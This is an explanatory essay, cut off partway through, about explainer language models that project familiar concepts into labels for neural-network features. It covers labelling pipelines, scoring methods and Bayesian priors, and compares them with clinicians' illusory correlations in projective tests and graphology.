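# Explainer Models That Read Familiar Concepts into Features They Do Not Understand

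## How a neuron or feature gets a label

Automated interpretability uses language models to write short descriptions of what the internal parts of other neural networks respond to. Researchers turned to it because modern networks have far too many parts for people to inspect by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) give a typical case in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They collected the passages on which one internal feature of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, was most active, and showed them to a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's description was "the concept of a buffer", meaning something that separates or shields one thing from another, whether in chemistry, in data processing or as a physical barrier.

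When the same researchers drew passages from the feature's whole range of activity, Llama's description expanded to include "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the last from the television show. "Buffer" and "Buffy" share only their first four letters. Most of the earlier description is about shielding and separating, and Llama may have drawn this from the usual meaning of "buffer" rather than from what activates the feature. The wider description also mentions zones and cushions, but its wording doesn't show whether the feature is active on those words or Llama added them as a gloss.

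A short description of this kind is called a label, and the model or person that writes it is the explainer. Readers can't tell from the label alone whether it came from the feature or from the explainer.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers. A neuron is roughly one position in such a list. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) place it more precisely among the intermediate values of a layer's feed-forward part, and count it as active on a token when its value there, called its activation, is positive. The network being studied is called the subject model.

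Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a particular mixture of neurons. These directions overlap, so any one neuron takes part in representing many concepts. Barez and colleagues still call this a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough dimensions for every concept.

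A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the subject model. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer vector *f*, and its decoder rebuilds the original from *f*:

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)  and  *x̂* = *Vf* + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the values in *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to bring *x̂* close to *x*, with a penalty on activity in *f* so that only a few entries are above zero at a time. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines an autoencoder that turns 3,584 numbers from Gemma 2 9B into 16,384. In autoencoders of this kind, fewer than 1 percent of the entries are typically active on a given input. Each entry of *f* is a feature, and the matching column of *V* is its direction in the subject model.

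Nothing in that objective refers to human concepts, so the features come out without names, and any given feature may or may not stand for a single thing. On average, they seem easier to describe than neurons. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for autoencoder features had a median score of 0.76 on a test where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.62 for neurons from the same model. Neurons and autoencoder features go through the same labelling steps, so from here on "feature" means either one.

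### From recorded activity to a label

For language models, the method dates to May 2023, when *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. There were 307,200 neurons, according to OpenAI's announcement of the same title. Just over 1,000 of the labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and the vast majority scored poorly.

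Most later work keeps the same basic procedure. Paulo and colleagues released their version as an open-source library called Delphi. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne call Delphi the current standard.

1. Researchers run the subject model over a large collection of texts, the probe dataset, and record each feature's activation on every token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens from a public training corpus. About 15 percent of the features in their larger Gemma autoencoder were never active on it, which left nothing to label them from.
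2. They choose examples for each feature. These may be the top-activating examples, the passages on which the feature is most active, or a sample from its whole range. Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages of 32 tokens each, and accepted that the pipeline would miss patterns that stretch over longer passages. The two descriptions of the buffer feature differ because of this step.
3. They show the examples to the explainer, with the active tokens between marks and a list of activation strengths after each passage. The prompt asks for a short summary of what the passages have in common. It forbids lists of possible interpretations and allows the explainer to pass over uninformative examples. (Some newer explainers read activations or feature directions themselves, as *SAE it out loud* describes.)
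4. The explainer returns a label. On Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, one GPT-2 feature carries the label "references to Marvel, including characters, movies, and studios".
5. A scorer, usually another language model, receives the label without the activations and has to work out from it when the feature is active.

At this scale nobody sits and reads the results. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels for a million features at $200.

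Labelling is older in computer vision. Network Dissection, from 2017, compared the region of an image where a neuron was active with regions that people had already outlined and named. The neuron took the name with the best overlap, measured as the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. CLIP-Dissect, from 2023, needs no outlines. It uses CLIP, a model that can measure how well a picture fits a phrase, to match the images that most activate a neuron against a large list of candidate phrases. Both methods can return only labels that are on their list. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that was first matched to "pool table". When a language model could propose its own candidates, "weightlifting" activated the neuron more strongly. Readers can at least inspect a fixed list to see which labels were possible, which they can't do when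 a language model writes free text.

### Three scores

Bills and colleagues tested their labels by simulation. The scorer reads the label and a passage, then predicts an activation for every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded values. A perfect prediction gives 1 and a useless one gives about 0. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature with a long label about conjunctions and logical operators. Given a sentence containing "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs", the scorer correctly predicted activity only on "plus".

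In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in each one, rather than scoring individual tokens. If the label is about American football positions, particularly the tight end, the scorer should answer yes for a passage about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The score is the fraction of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5 when there are as many active passages as inactive ones.

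In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right place. For the same football label, marking "tight end" is correct, but marking "about" and "men" in a sentence on line coaches is wrong. Random guessing would again score 0.5. The research group EleutherAI, where the pipeline originated, creates the incorrectly marked passages by marking randomly chosen tokens on which the feature was inactive.

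Inactive cases matter because a label can be too broad as well as too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it covers many inactive cases along with every active one, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't".

Paulo and colleagues compared labels from several explainers with random ones. These are their median scores:

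| Source of the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| A person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

A typical label is at least partly related to its feature, since an unrelated label would score like the random labels in the top row. But a label can get a middling score even if much of it is invented. The buffer label, including the part about shielding, scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident labels.

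### Projection, and four kinds of feature that invite it

Projection is content in a label that comes from the explainer's expectations and not from the feature's behaviour. It differs from error because it is defined by where the content came from. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 Delphi labels by hand and judged that 19 failed their criteria. Most of those 19 were too broad or too narrow, or described a feature's inputs when they should have described its effect on the output. Elsewhere, they mention a label that tied a feature to the preposition "on" when the feature responds to nouns about television. The explainer may just have picked out a neighbouring word in phrases like "on television", which would be a misreading of the evidence and not a projection. A projected label can also be correct, since an explainer might write "legal language" out of habit and be right.

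A rough test for projection is to imagine the same explainer labeling a feature that behaved differently. Any part of the label that would still appear is projected. By this test, projection is a matter of degree, and most labels probably contain a little. Kim and colleagues note that different explainers have different priors and often give contradictory explanations of the same feature.

The risk is greatest where the explainer does not understand what it is looking at, and this can happen for quite different reasons.

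Some features have no pattern. Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to sort the 16,384 features of one autoencoder. Each researcher sorted about a hundred by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. For each researcher, 43 to 46 percent of the features ended up in the "noisy" class, meaning that they were active on passages with nothing in common. These percentages are uncertain because the hand-sorted samples were small and the classifier's judgements agreed poorly with a more careful reference set. Some apparently noisy features may also have a consistent effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that had no simple description in terms of inputs, but turning it up made the model produce words related to reputation. Still, the only correct label for a feature that really is noise is "no pattern", and the standard prompt calls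 for something else.

A polysemantic feature responds to too many patterns for a short label to describe. Suppose a neuron is active on legal clauses and cake recipes. An explainer limited to one sentence may name only the more common pattern. Or it may choose a label broad enough to cover both, such as "formal instructions", and so attribute to the neuron a concept it does not represent.

Some features respond to surface patterns, above all spelling. An explainer that reads for meaning can miss these patterns, because it will find some meaning in almost any set of real words. A researcher in the study by Kim and colleagues found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne report a feature for tokens ending in "u" that the explainer described as "short substrings";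 they think that current models struggle to spot patterns of letters from a handful of examples. People seem to have a similar weakness, since another researcher in Kim and colleagues' study remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. The buffer feature may well respond to a surface pattern too.

The last possibility is a real pattern for which people have no word. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which need not match anything humans can name. OpenAI raised the same possibility in 2023. Good examples are scarce, almost by definition, and Barez and colleagues call the question underexplored. To an explainer with only familiar concepts, such a pattern looks just like noise, because the passages seem to have nothing in common in either case. If a familiar word happens to fit a few of them, that word can become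 the label.

### What people do with labels

Labels let people search a model's features by topic. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, published a searchable map of 16,384 labelled features and concluded from it that many of them deal with programming and code. This conclusion about the model depends on the labels. People also use labels to choose which feature to turn up or down to steer a model's behaviour, and Paulo and colleagues expect better labels to help in locating and editing what a model knows. If a label is wrong, the intervention changes something other than what the user intended.

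Safety work depends most on these labels. OpenAI said it wanted to use the method to detect alignment and safety problems before and after a model's release, and Kim and colleagues built their system for researchers who check features ahead of safety audits. An auditor might search the labels for "deception". If the explainer wrongly used that word in a label, the auditor loses some time and may raise a false alarm. It is worse if a feature that does track deception is labeled something like "formal tone", because the search will miss it. People are also unlikely to find that feature by chance, since a single autoencoder commonly has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and Kim and colleagues note that studies typically check around a hundred by hand.

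## Where an explainer's expectations can enter a label

An explainer can get a label wrong without projecting anything, because even a careful reader will sometimes choose the wrong description when the passages are ambiguous. Errors caused by ambiguity should go in all directions, so that the explainer mistakes a spelling rule for a topic about as often as the reverse, while projection skews errors toward the kind of description the explainer expects.

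Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, define this kind of bias as the strength a person or model perceives in a relation minus the strength the evidence supports. Nobody can observe perceived strength directly, so they compare answers with a neutral baseline. When subjects choose between two companies with the same ratio of good to bad news, for instance, the baseline is an even split. Real features rarely have such a baseline, because nobody knows the correct label in advance. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, warns that when a concept is hard to interpret, the problem may be the model, the set of concepts or the interpretation, and that researchers lack ways to tell which.

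An explainer's expectations could plausibly enter a label through the explainer's priors, the choice of examples, the wording of the prompt, the breadth of the label, or a scorer that shares the explainer's tendencies. These are hypotheses, and more than one may apply to the same label.

### Prior belief

An explainer has some idea of what features usually respond to before it reads a single passage. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine such an idea with evidence:

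P(*h* | *E*) = P(*E* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*E* | *h′*) P(*h′*)

Here *h* is a hypothesis about the feature and *E* is the set of passages shown. The prior, P(*h*), is how probable the hypothesis was before the passages were seen. The likelihood, P(*E* | *h*), is how probable these passages would be if the hypothesis were true. The sum runs over every hypothesis the explainer considers. The posterior, P(*h* | *E*), is the probability of the hypothesis given the passages.

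Suppose the marked words are "station", "static" and "standard", in passages about radio. The feature might respond to radio as a topic, to an odd spelling rule (words that start with "sta"), or to nothing in particular. The spelling rule accounts for the marks better, because a radio feature should also have been active on "antenna" and "frequency". But the explainer expects topics far more often than spelling rules. With invented numbers:

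| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | Posterior from equal priors | Posterior after a second batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar topic | 0.60 | 0.02 | 69% | 17% | 32% |
| Odd spelling rule | 0.05 | 0.10 | 29% | 83% | 68% |
| No pattern | 0.35 | 0.001 | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |

The passages are five times as likely under the spelling rule as under the topic, but the topic's prior probability was twelve times as high. The topic therefore ends up 2.4 times as probable as the spelling rule, with a probability of 69 percent. With equal priors, the spelling rule would have received 83 percent.

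More evidence can correct this. A second batch of passages, independent of the first and equally strong, would shift the odds by another factor of five and put the spelling rule ahead. But the standard pipeline shows the explainer only one batch, and more passages about radio would not be independent evidence because they all share the same coincidence.

A hypothesis the explainer never considers has a prior of zero, so its posterior is zero however well it fits the evidence. If the explainer in the example never considers spelling, it gives the topic explanation a probability of 97 percent after the first batch and 99.9 percent after the second. The passages that should have corrected the explainer make it more confident, because the only alternative left, "no pattern", fits them even worse. OpenAI reported many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand, and a missing hypothesis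 is one possible reason.

Language models behave roughly like Bayesian reasoners in simple settings. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats learning from examples in a prompt as Bayesian inference over hidden concepts. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models the results of biased coin flips. The models often started from biased priors but updated in a broadly Bayesian way, and most of their remaining error came from the priors. A coin has only one unknown number, so this experiment doesn't test whether a model can think up its own hypotheses, as an explainer must.

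Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, describe a real label that looks like this error. In their system, a language model proposes several explanations of a feature, writes new texts to test them, and revises them according to the feature's activations. One feature of the open model GPT-OSS-20B had a Neuronpedia label about land-based contexts such as habitats, ecosystems and planets. Tests on the new texts showed that it responded to the exact token "terrestrial" and to fragments of that word. A prior in favour of topics would explain the mistake, but the explainer may have seen only passages that fitted both readings, because texts containing "terrestrial" are usually about land and habitats.

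A cleaner test would use made-up features with known rules, some based on familiar topics and others on odd spellings, and passages that are equally informative about each. A prior favoring topics would cause more mistakes on the spellings, and these extra mistakes would become rarer as the explainer saw more passages. Other mistakes would be equally common in both groups. It may also be possible to measure priors. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) works backwards from a model's answers to the prior that would produce them. It does this for social bias, but the same approach could be used to estimate how strongly an explainer favors topics.

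### Why an explainer needs priors

Even a good explainer needs priors to learn from a few examples, because any finite set of passages fits infinitely many rules.

*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) uses a number game to study this kind of learning. A program produces 2, 16 and 4, and the player judges which other numbers up to 100 it would produce. People tend to favour powers of two over even numbers, though both fit. If the program draws at random from a set of |*h*| numbers, the likelihood of *n* examples is 1/|*h*|ⁿ. The range contains 7 powers of two and 50 even numbers, so three examples favour the powers of two by (50/7)³, or about 364 to one.

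By the same arithmetic, however, the set that contains only 2, 4 and 16 does better than the powers of two by about 13 to one. A learner avoids this useless answer only by giving it little or no prior probability. The Bayesian model in the study considers only 33 rules, such as primes and multiples of five.

An explainer with forty short passages is in the same position, since "active on exactly these forty passages" would fit perfectly. Its accuracy depends on whether its priors match how common each kind of feature is. If the priors in the radio example were accurate, an explainer that chose the topic in such cases would be right 69 percent of the time, but wrong every time the feature was a spelling rule.

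### Which examples the explainer sees

Whether a concept and a feature go together depends on four counts. Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, in *Illusory Correlation*, arrange such counts in a four-fold table, using the supposed link between full moons and crime. Here is the same table for a feature and the concept "formal prose", with invented numbers:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
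| Formal prose | A: 18 | B: 18 |
| Other prose | C: 2 | D: 2 |

Top-activating examples include only passages on which the feature is active. Eighteen of the 20 examples are formal prose, but so are 18 of 20 random passages on which the feature is inactive. The difference in proportions is 18/20 − 18/20 = 0, so the feature has no association with formal prose in this sample. If only 2 of the 20 inactive passages had been formal, the difference would have been 0.8, but the explainer would have been given the same examples.

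People often judge from cell A even when they have the whole table, a habit that may help explain clinicians' faith in projective tests. An explainer that receives only top-activating examples has to judge this way, filling in the right-hand column from its own expectations about ordinary text. If it assumes that formal prose is unusual, but the probe dataset is full of it, the label will describe the dataset rather than the feature.

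*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's original method, which ran 60,000 excerpts through the subject model and showed GPT-4 only the five with the highest activations. Excerpts contain inactive tokens as well as active ones, so the explainer has some evidence for the right-hand column. The inactive tokens may be enough to rule out radio in favour of "sta", because "antenna" appears unmarked in the same sentence. They don't help with formal prose, because they are in formal passages too.

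Some researchers also show the explainer texts that do not activate the feature. The prompt in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) includes such texts and instructs the explainer to rule out any concept that appears in them. Running an explainer with and without these texts would show how much the selection of active texts affects the label. If "formal prose" disappears from the label once the explainer sees inactive passages that are just as formal, selection was responsible, because an explainer that had misread the active passages would have little reason to drop the phrase.

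### A prompt that presupposes a pattern

Many prompts tell the explainer that there is something to find. The explainer prompt in *C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, begins by stating that each neuron activates on "some particular word/words/substring/concept". *DLM-Scope* (2026) uses the same phrase. In *C²R*, the scorer may answer "None" if it predicts that no passage will activate the feature, but the explainer has no such option.

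The prompt that Paulo and colleagues used makes no such claim about every feature, but it requires the answer to end with an interpretation. It may also encourage embellishment, because an explainer could easily learn from one of its worked examples that a good label has a theme as well as a pattern. The example marks idioms such as "over the moon" and gives the label "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." In a version with step-by-step reasoning, the sample answer starts with the idioms, then adds the positive sentiment after a check for anything missed.

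A prompt that rules out "no pattern" gives that explanation a prior of zero. Suppose the passages are unrelated, the priors are the same as before, and the likelihood of the passages is 0.0002 under the topic explanation, 0.0001 under the spelling rule and 0.001 under no pattern. An explainer that considers all three would give "no pattern" a probability of 74 percent. If the prompt rules out "no pattern", the explainer would give the topic 96 percent.

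Paulo and colleagues expect a feature with no simple interpretation to get a label that scores badly, so a low score can serve in place of a "no pattern" label. This protects a user who checks the score, but someone who searches a feature map for "deception" may see only the label.

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) tells its explainer that each neuron looks for "some particular thing" and that features should have a single clear explanation, but also asks it to note when there isn't one. Researchers could test the effect of this wording by changing only the instruction and keeping the explainer and passages the same. An explainer that mistook a coincidence for a pattern should still report it, while one that was only complying with the prompt should stop. Experiments on random data have tried a version of this by allowing "random" as an answer.

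### Labels that fit almost anything

An explainer that can't find the pattern may write something too broad to be clearly wrong. In a sample of labels that Paulo and colleagues chose without regard to quality, one begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts" and goes on to include organisations, resources and "varied applications and contexts", so almost any sentence contains a match. The label scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, which suggests it has some value, but much the same words would suit thousands of other features. Most of the label is projection by the test of imagining a feature that behaved differently.

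Sometimes the examples cause this. For another feature, top-activating passages led to a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89 on both tests. Passages from the feature's whole range led to one about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54 and 0.57. The wider sample had improved the "buffer" label but lowered this one's scores. Prompts can add to the problem. *DLM-Scope* tells its explainer not to be "overly specific" and to cover most or all of the activating words, but doesn't warn it against being too broad, while the prompt in *C²R* warns against both.

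In the number game, a larger set makes any particular examples less likely, so a learner that followed the arithmetic would avoid needlessly broad rules. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that language models mostly didn't do this on their own. Llama 3 8B accepted 85 percent of the candidate numbers, while people accepted 24 percent. When the prompt listed the properties of each number, most of the models moved towards narrower rules, and GPT-4o came close to human judgements. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer explainers may need less help.

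A label can score well even when it is too broad. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of data points. In these terms, a broad label covers the feature's set and many other points. Suppose a label fits every active passage and 10 percent of inactive ones. On a test with 100 active and 100 inactive passages, it gets 190 right, a score of 0.95. But if the feature is active in only one passage in a thousand, fewer than 1 percent of the passages that fit the label will activate it. Paulo and colleagues found that most of their features were active on an even smaller share of the data.

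Writing new text from the label is a harsher test. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature whose Neuronpedia label mentioned coding syntax, web development and programming instructions. A text about an HTML template, written to fit this label, produced an activation of 0, while a text written from a narrower label about the Dart programming language produced 135.54. This is a single example from a paper promoting the method that wrote the narrower label, but it shows that a text can fit a broad label without activating the feature.

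Researchers can check whether a label is a catch-all by swapping labels between features. A catch-all should fit other features about as well as its own, whereas a label that is merely mistaken should fit its own feature badly.

### A scorer with the same habits

In the main experiments by Paulo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the labels and scored them. In *SAGE*, GPT-5 did every step, from proposing explanations to judging the results. Kim and colleagues warn that a model may favour its own labels, and that even different explainers may agree because they share biases. They also used Llama in both roles, but argue that the risk is smaller because their scorer sorts passages rather than rating the label.

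The recorded activations determine which of a scorer's answers are correct, so a label can't get a good score just because the scorer would have produced the same label. Habits shared by the explainer and the scorer could still matter when a label is vague. Suppose an explainer writes "formal tone" for a feature that responds to legal text. A scorer built on the same model might also take "formal tone" to mean mainly contracts and court rulings, and so predict the activations well. A person would think of academic papers and wedding invitations too, and would be misled by the label despite its high score.

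If a scorer shares a habit with the explainer that inflates scores, labels from the scorer's own model would lose more than others when a different model or a person replaced it. Ordinary scoring mistakes should not favour those labels. Paulo and colleagues found that Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar distributions of fuzzing and detection scores to the same labels. This counts against a large effect, though two models trained on much the same text may share habits.

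Human annotators are a more independent check. In *C²R*, three annotators repeated both the labelling and the prediction for 30 features, and their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3 percent of the time. The correlation between the resulting scores was lower, at 0.74. Most passages in the paper's sample test have nothing to do with the label, so people and the model could agree often even if they disagreed about the difficult cases.

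## What clinicians saw in projective tests

People also read familiar meanings into unclear material, and psychologists have studied this for decades in clinicians who interpret projective tests. These tests present an ambiguous picture or an open-ended task, so much of the answer has to come from the person taking the test. In *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (2000), Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb reviewed research on the Rorschach, the Thematic Apperception Test and human figure drawings.

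In the Rorschach, people look at ten symmetrical inkblots and say what each one looks like. The Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach made the blots by dripping ink onto paper and folding it, according to *The Legacy of Hermann Rorschach and His Inkblots*. He scored each answer by whether it used the whole blot or a detail, whether shape or colour prompted it, and whether the person saw movement.

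In the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), people tell stories about drawings of unclear social situations. In one drawing, a woman grabs the arm of a man who is looking away. One of the 31 cards is blank.

In the Draw-a-Person test, which Karen Machover published in 1949, people draw a person and then another of the opposite sex. Clinicians often look for "signs" in the drawings. *What's Wrong with This Picture?*, Lilienfeld's summary of the research in Scientific American, gives large eyes as a supposed sign of paranoia and long neckties as a supposed sign of sexual aggression.

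Clinicians used these tests widely. In a 1995 survey, 82 percent of clinical psychologists said they gave the Rorschach at least occasionally, and 43 percent said they gave it frequently or always.

### Two projections

The tests depend on the idea that people reveal something of themselves when they interpret an ambiguous picture. Freud used "projection" for a defence mechanism in which people unconsciously attribute their own bad traits to others. Laboratory studies have given that theory little support, but Lilienfeld and colleagues point out that most of the tests rely only on the much less controversial claim that personality and experience influence how people interpret unclear things. If that is right, a clinician can infer something about a person from their answers.

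But the answers are ambiguous too, so the clinician has to interpret them. *Test results are what you think they are* (Chapman and Chapman, 1982) suggests that the Rorschach and Draw-a-Person may be "projective tests in more ways than one", because clinicians may put their own preconceptions into their descriptions of patients.

This second projection is the one that resembles labelling. The patient corresponds to the subject model, the patient's answers to the recorded activations, and the clinician to the explainer. Suppose a patient sees a mask in an inkblot, and the clinician writes that the patient is secretive. The patient may be secretive, or the clinician may only be associating masks with secrecy.

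### Signs that students rediscovered

*Clinical psychologists' ability to use the Draw-A-Person test as an indicator* (Schaeffer, 1964) reported that studies of specific signs in the drawings had typically produced negative results, although clinicians liked only the Rorschach better. Loren and Jean Chapman wanted to know why clinicians kept seeing the signs in their patients.

Watts and colleagues describe a 1967 study in which Loren and Jean Chapman first asked clinical psychologists which features of a drawing went with particular symptoms and traits. The clinicians largely agreed. Ninety-one percent linked unusual eyes to suspiciousness, and 82 percent linked a large or emphasised head to intelligence. Manuals for the drawing test listed the same links, but many earlier studies had failed to confirm them.

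Clinicians could reply that they had seen these patterns in real patients. So the Chapmans showed drawings to students who didn't know the test. Each drawing came with two statements about the man who had supposedly made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about his manliness. The Chapmans took the statements from six symptoms that clinicians had linked to signs in the drawings, and paired them with the drawings at random, so no sign had any real connection with a symptom.

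The students then said which features had gone with which symptoms, and they named the same signs as the clinicians, including unusual eyes for suspiciousness and broad shoulders for manliness. Psychologists call this an illusory correlation, in which people report a link between two things that are unrelated in the data, less closely related than reported, or related in the opposite direction.

The students had no patients to learn from, and they could not have learned the links from the drawings they were shown. They most likely relied on everyday associations, such as those between eyes and watchfulness or heads and brains. Clinicians have the same associations, which would also explain why so many of them agreed.

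Giving students more time with the drawings did not weaken the effect either. In the first version of the experiment, students saw each drawing for 30 seconds. The Chapmans later had students go through the drawings once a day for three days, and in another version let them look for as long as they liked.

In 1969 the Chapmans repeated the study with the Rorschach and homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classed as a disorder. Most clinicians reported that certain answers, such as seeing feminine clothing or genitals in the blots, were signs of homosexuality. Students reported the same signs from materials in which those answers had no correlation with homosexuality. Other researchers have found similar results with a test in which people complete unfinished sentences.

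### When expectations differ

Nearly everyone in the Chapmans' experiments probably held the same associations, so stronger evidence would come from comparing readers who see the same material but expect different things.

Ben-Shakhar, Bar-Hillel and colleagues (1996), in *Seek and Ye Shall Find*, gave expert clinicians sets of test results that included the Rorschach, the TAT and Draw-a-Person. Half of the clinicians also received a suggestion that the person had borderline personality disorder, and the other half received a suggestion of paranoid personality disorder. The suggestion was part of a background story in one study and part of the instructions in a second. The paper's subtitle, "Test Results Are What You Hypothesize They Are", states the outcome. This design is close to the test for projection in labels, with the roles reversed. The evidence stays the same while the expectation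 changes, so any part of the reading that changes with the expectation must have come from it.

Watts and colleagues describe a related experiment by Tomarken, Mineka and Cook (1989). Women with high or low fear of snakes or spiders looked at slides of the animals, and of flowers and mushrooms. A tone, a shock or nothing followed each slide, and all three were equally common after every kind of picture. The women with high fear overestimated how often a shock had followed the animals, and did so more than the women with low fear. Both groups saw the same slides, but they may have differed in ways other than fear because the experimenters could not assign fears at random.

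### Training didn't remove the effect

Dowling and Graham (1976) tested whether experts learn to ignore such associations, using the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire with fixed questions. It isn't a projective test, but its ten scales originally had suggestive names such as "Depression". Clinicians later switched to numbers, though many still knew the names.

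Dowling and Graham wrote items that each paired the name of an MMPI scale with two of ten statements about behaviour, such as "sleeps whenever possible". Each statement fitted the meaning of at least one scale but appeared equally often with every scale. Undergraduates still reported links to scales for six of the ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the MMPI reported links for nine.

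The course may have made the error worse by teaching the graduates what each scale was supposed to mean, which gave them more associations to draw on. The experiment can't establish this, because Dowling and Graham compared existing groups rather than assigning people to take the course. It does show that knowing a test well doesn't prevent the error.

Practising professionals seem to have the same problem. *School psychologists' diagnoses of learning disabilities* (1995) describes an experiment in which nationally certified psychologists read case files containing both relevant and irrelevant information and tended to base their diagnoses on false beliefs. Scientific American mentions a study in which experts who used the Draw-a-Person test were less accurate than graduate students at telling psychologically normal people from others.

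### Handwriting, and a real pattern that looks wrong

King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, studied graphology, the practice of judging personality from handwriting. They had 40 students copy the same recipe, then randomly paired each handwriting sample with an invented personality profile. Another 78 students, none of whom knew graphology's claims about these traits, studied the samples and profiles for 15 minutes. After handing these back, they judged how closely each handwriting feature went with each trait.

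Random pairing leaves small accidental correlations, so King and Koehler made a second set of profiles with all the scores reversed. A student who scored high on modesty in one set scored low in the other. If people judged from the profiles, the groups that saw the two sets should have given opposite, or at least unrelated, answers. Instead, their average answers correlated at 0.83.

A separate group of 80 students, who did not know the study was about handwriting, rated how similar the words for handwriting were in meaning to the words for personality. Their ratings accounted for 47 percent of the variation in the average judgements, whereas the accidental correlations accounted for about 2 percent or less in either group. The students leaned towards the graphologists' view on all six links that King and Koehler had taken from graphology books.

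Another possible explanation for this result is that some students, faced with 84 questions, felt obliged to report a few links even if they had noticed none. The instructions told them to answer zero if they saw no link, but people don't always follow such instructions. Similarly, a prompt that says there is a pattern may lead an explainer model to report one even if it has found none.

King and Koehler ran a second experiment with 58 new students, using profiles that contained real patterns for them to report. For four of the links, they built in correlations of 0.95 or more. Two of these correlations agreed with graphology, as when large writing went with egotism, and two went the opposite way, as when large writing went with modesty. A second set of profiles reversed all four correlations.

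| Link claimed by graphologists | Similarity in meaning | Judged link when none existed | Judged link when real | Judged link when the opposite was real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast writing and impulsiveness | 1.95 | 1.65 | 1.97 | −1.57 |
| Large writing and egotism | 0.93 | 1.30 | 1.93 | 0.50 |
| Expansive writing and extroversion | 1.01 | 0.85 | 1.90 | 0.12 |
| Rising writing and optimism | 0.77 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.02 |

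Similarity in meaning runs from −3 to 3, and the judgements run from −4 to 4. A positive number means agreement with graphology in the second and third columns, and agreement with the profiles in the last two. Each figure in the last two columns averages the two ends of the scale, such as large and small writing. If people had gone only by the profiles, those two columns would be identical.

The last column is the most worrying for labelling because its patterns were almost perfect, yet people saw them only faintly or missed them. King and Koehler say that people could generally tell which way the reversed links went, except for the link with speed. On average, though, only the judgements about size were clearly in the right direction.

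Fast writers in the profiles were cautious, but the students judged them impulsive almost as strongly as they did when the profiles supported that judgment. King and Koehler suggest this happened because speed and impulsiveness were the closest pair in meaning, and because speed was among the hardest features to judge from a page of writing. A reader who isn't sure whether a sample was written quickly can decide that it was after seeing "impulsive" next to it.

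Forty cases with a correlation of 0.98 should outweigh any moderate prior, so the students can't have made full use of the evidence. King and Koehler suggest several possible reasons. An association may influence which links people look for and how they interpret unclear cases. It may also lead them to give more weight to cases that fit it, or to remember those cases better.

The odd spelling rule from the radio example could lose to a familiar topic in the same way.

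### How well the tests measure anything

A test may still be useful even if its readers are biased, because its scores might be accurate when people interpret them by fixed rules. Psychologists have asked whether the tests have sound norms, whether scorers agree, and whether the scores measure what they are supposed to (validity).

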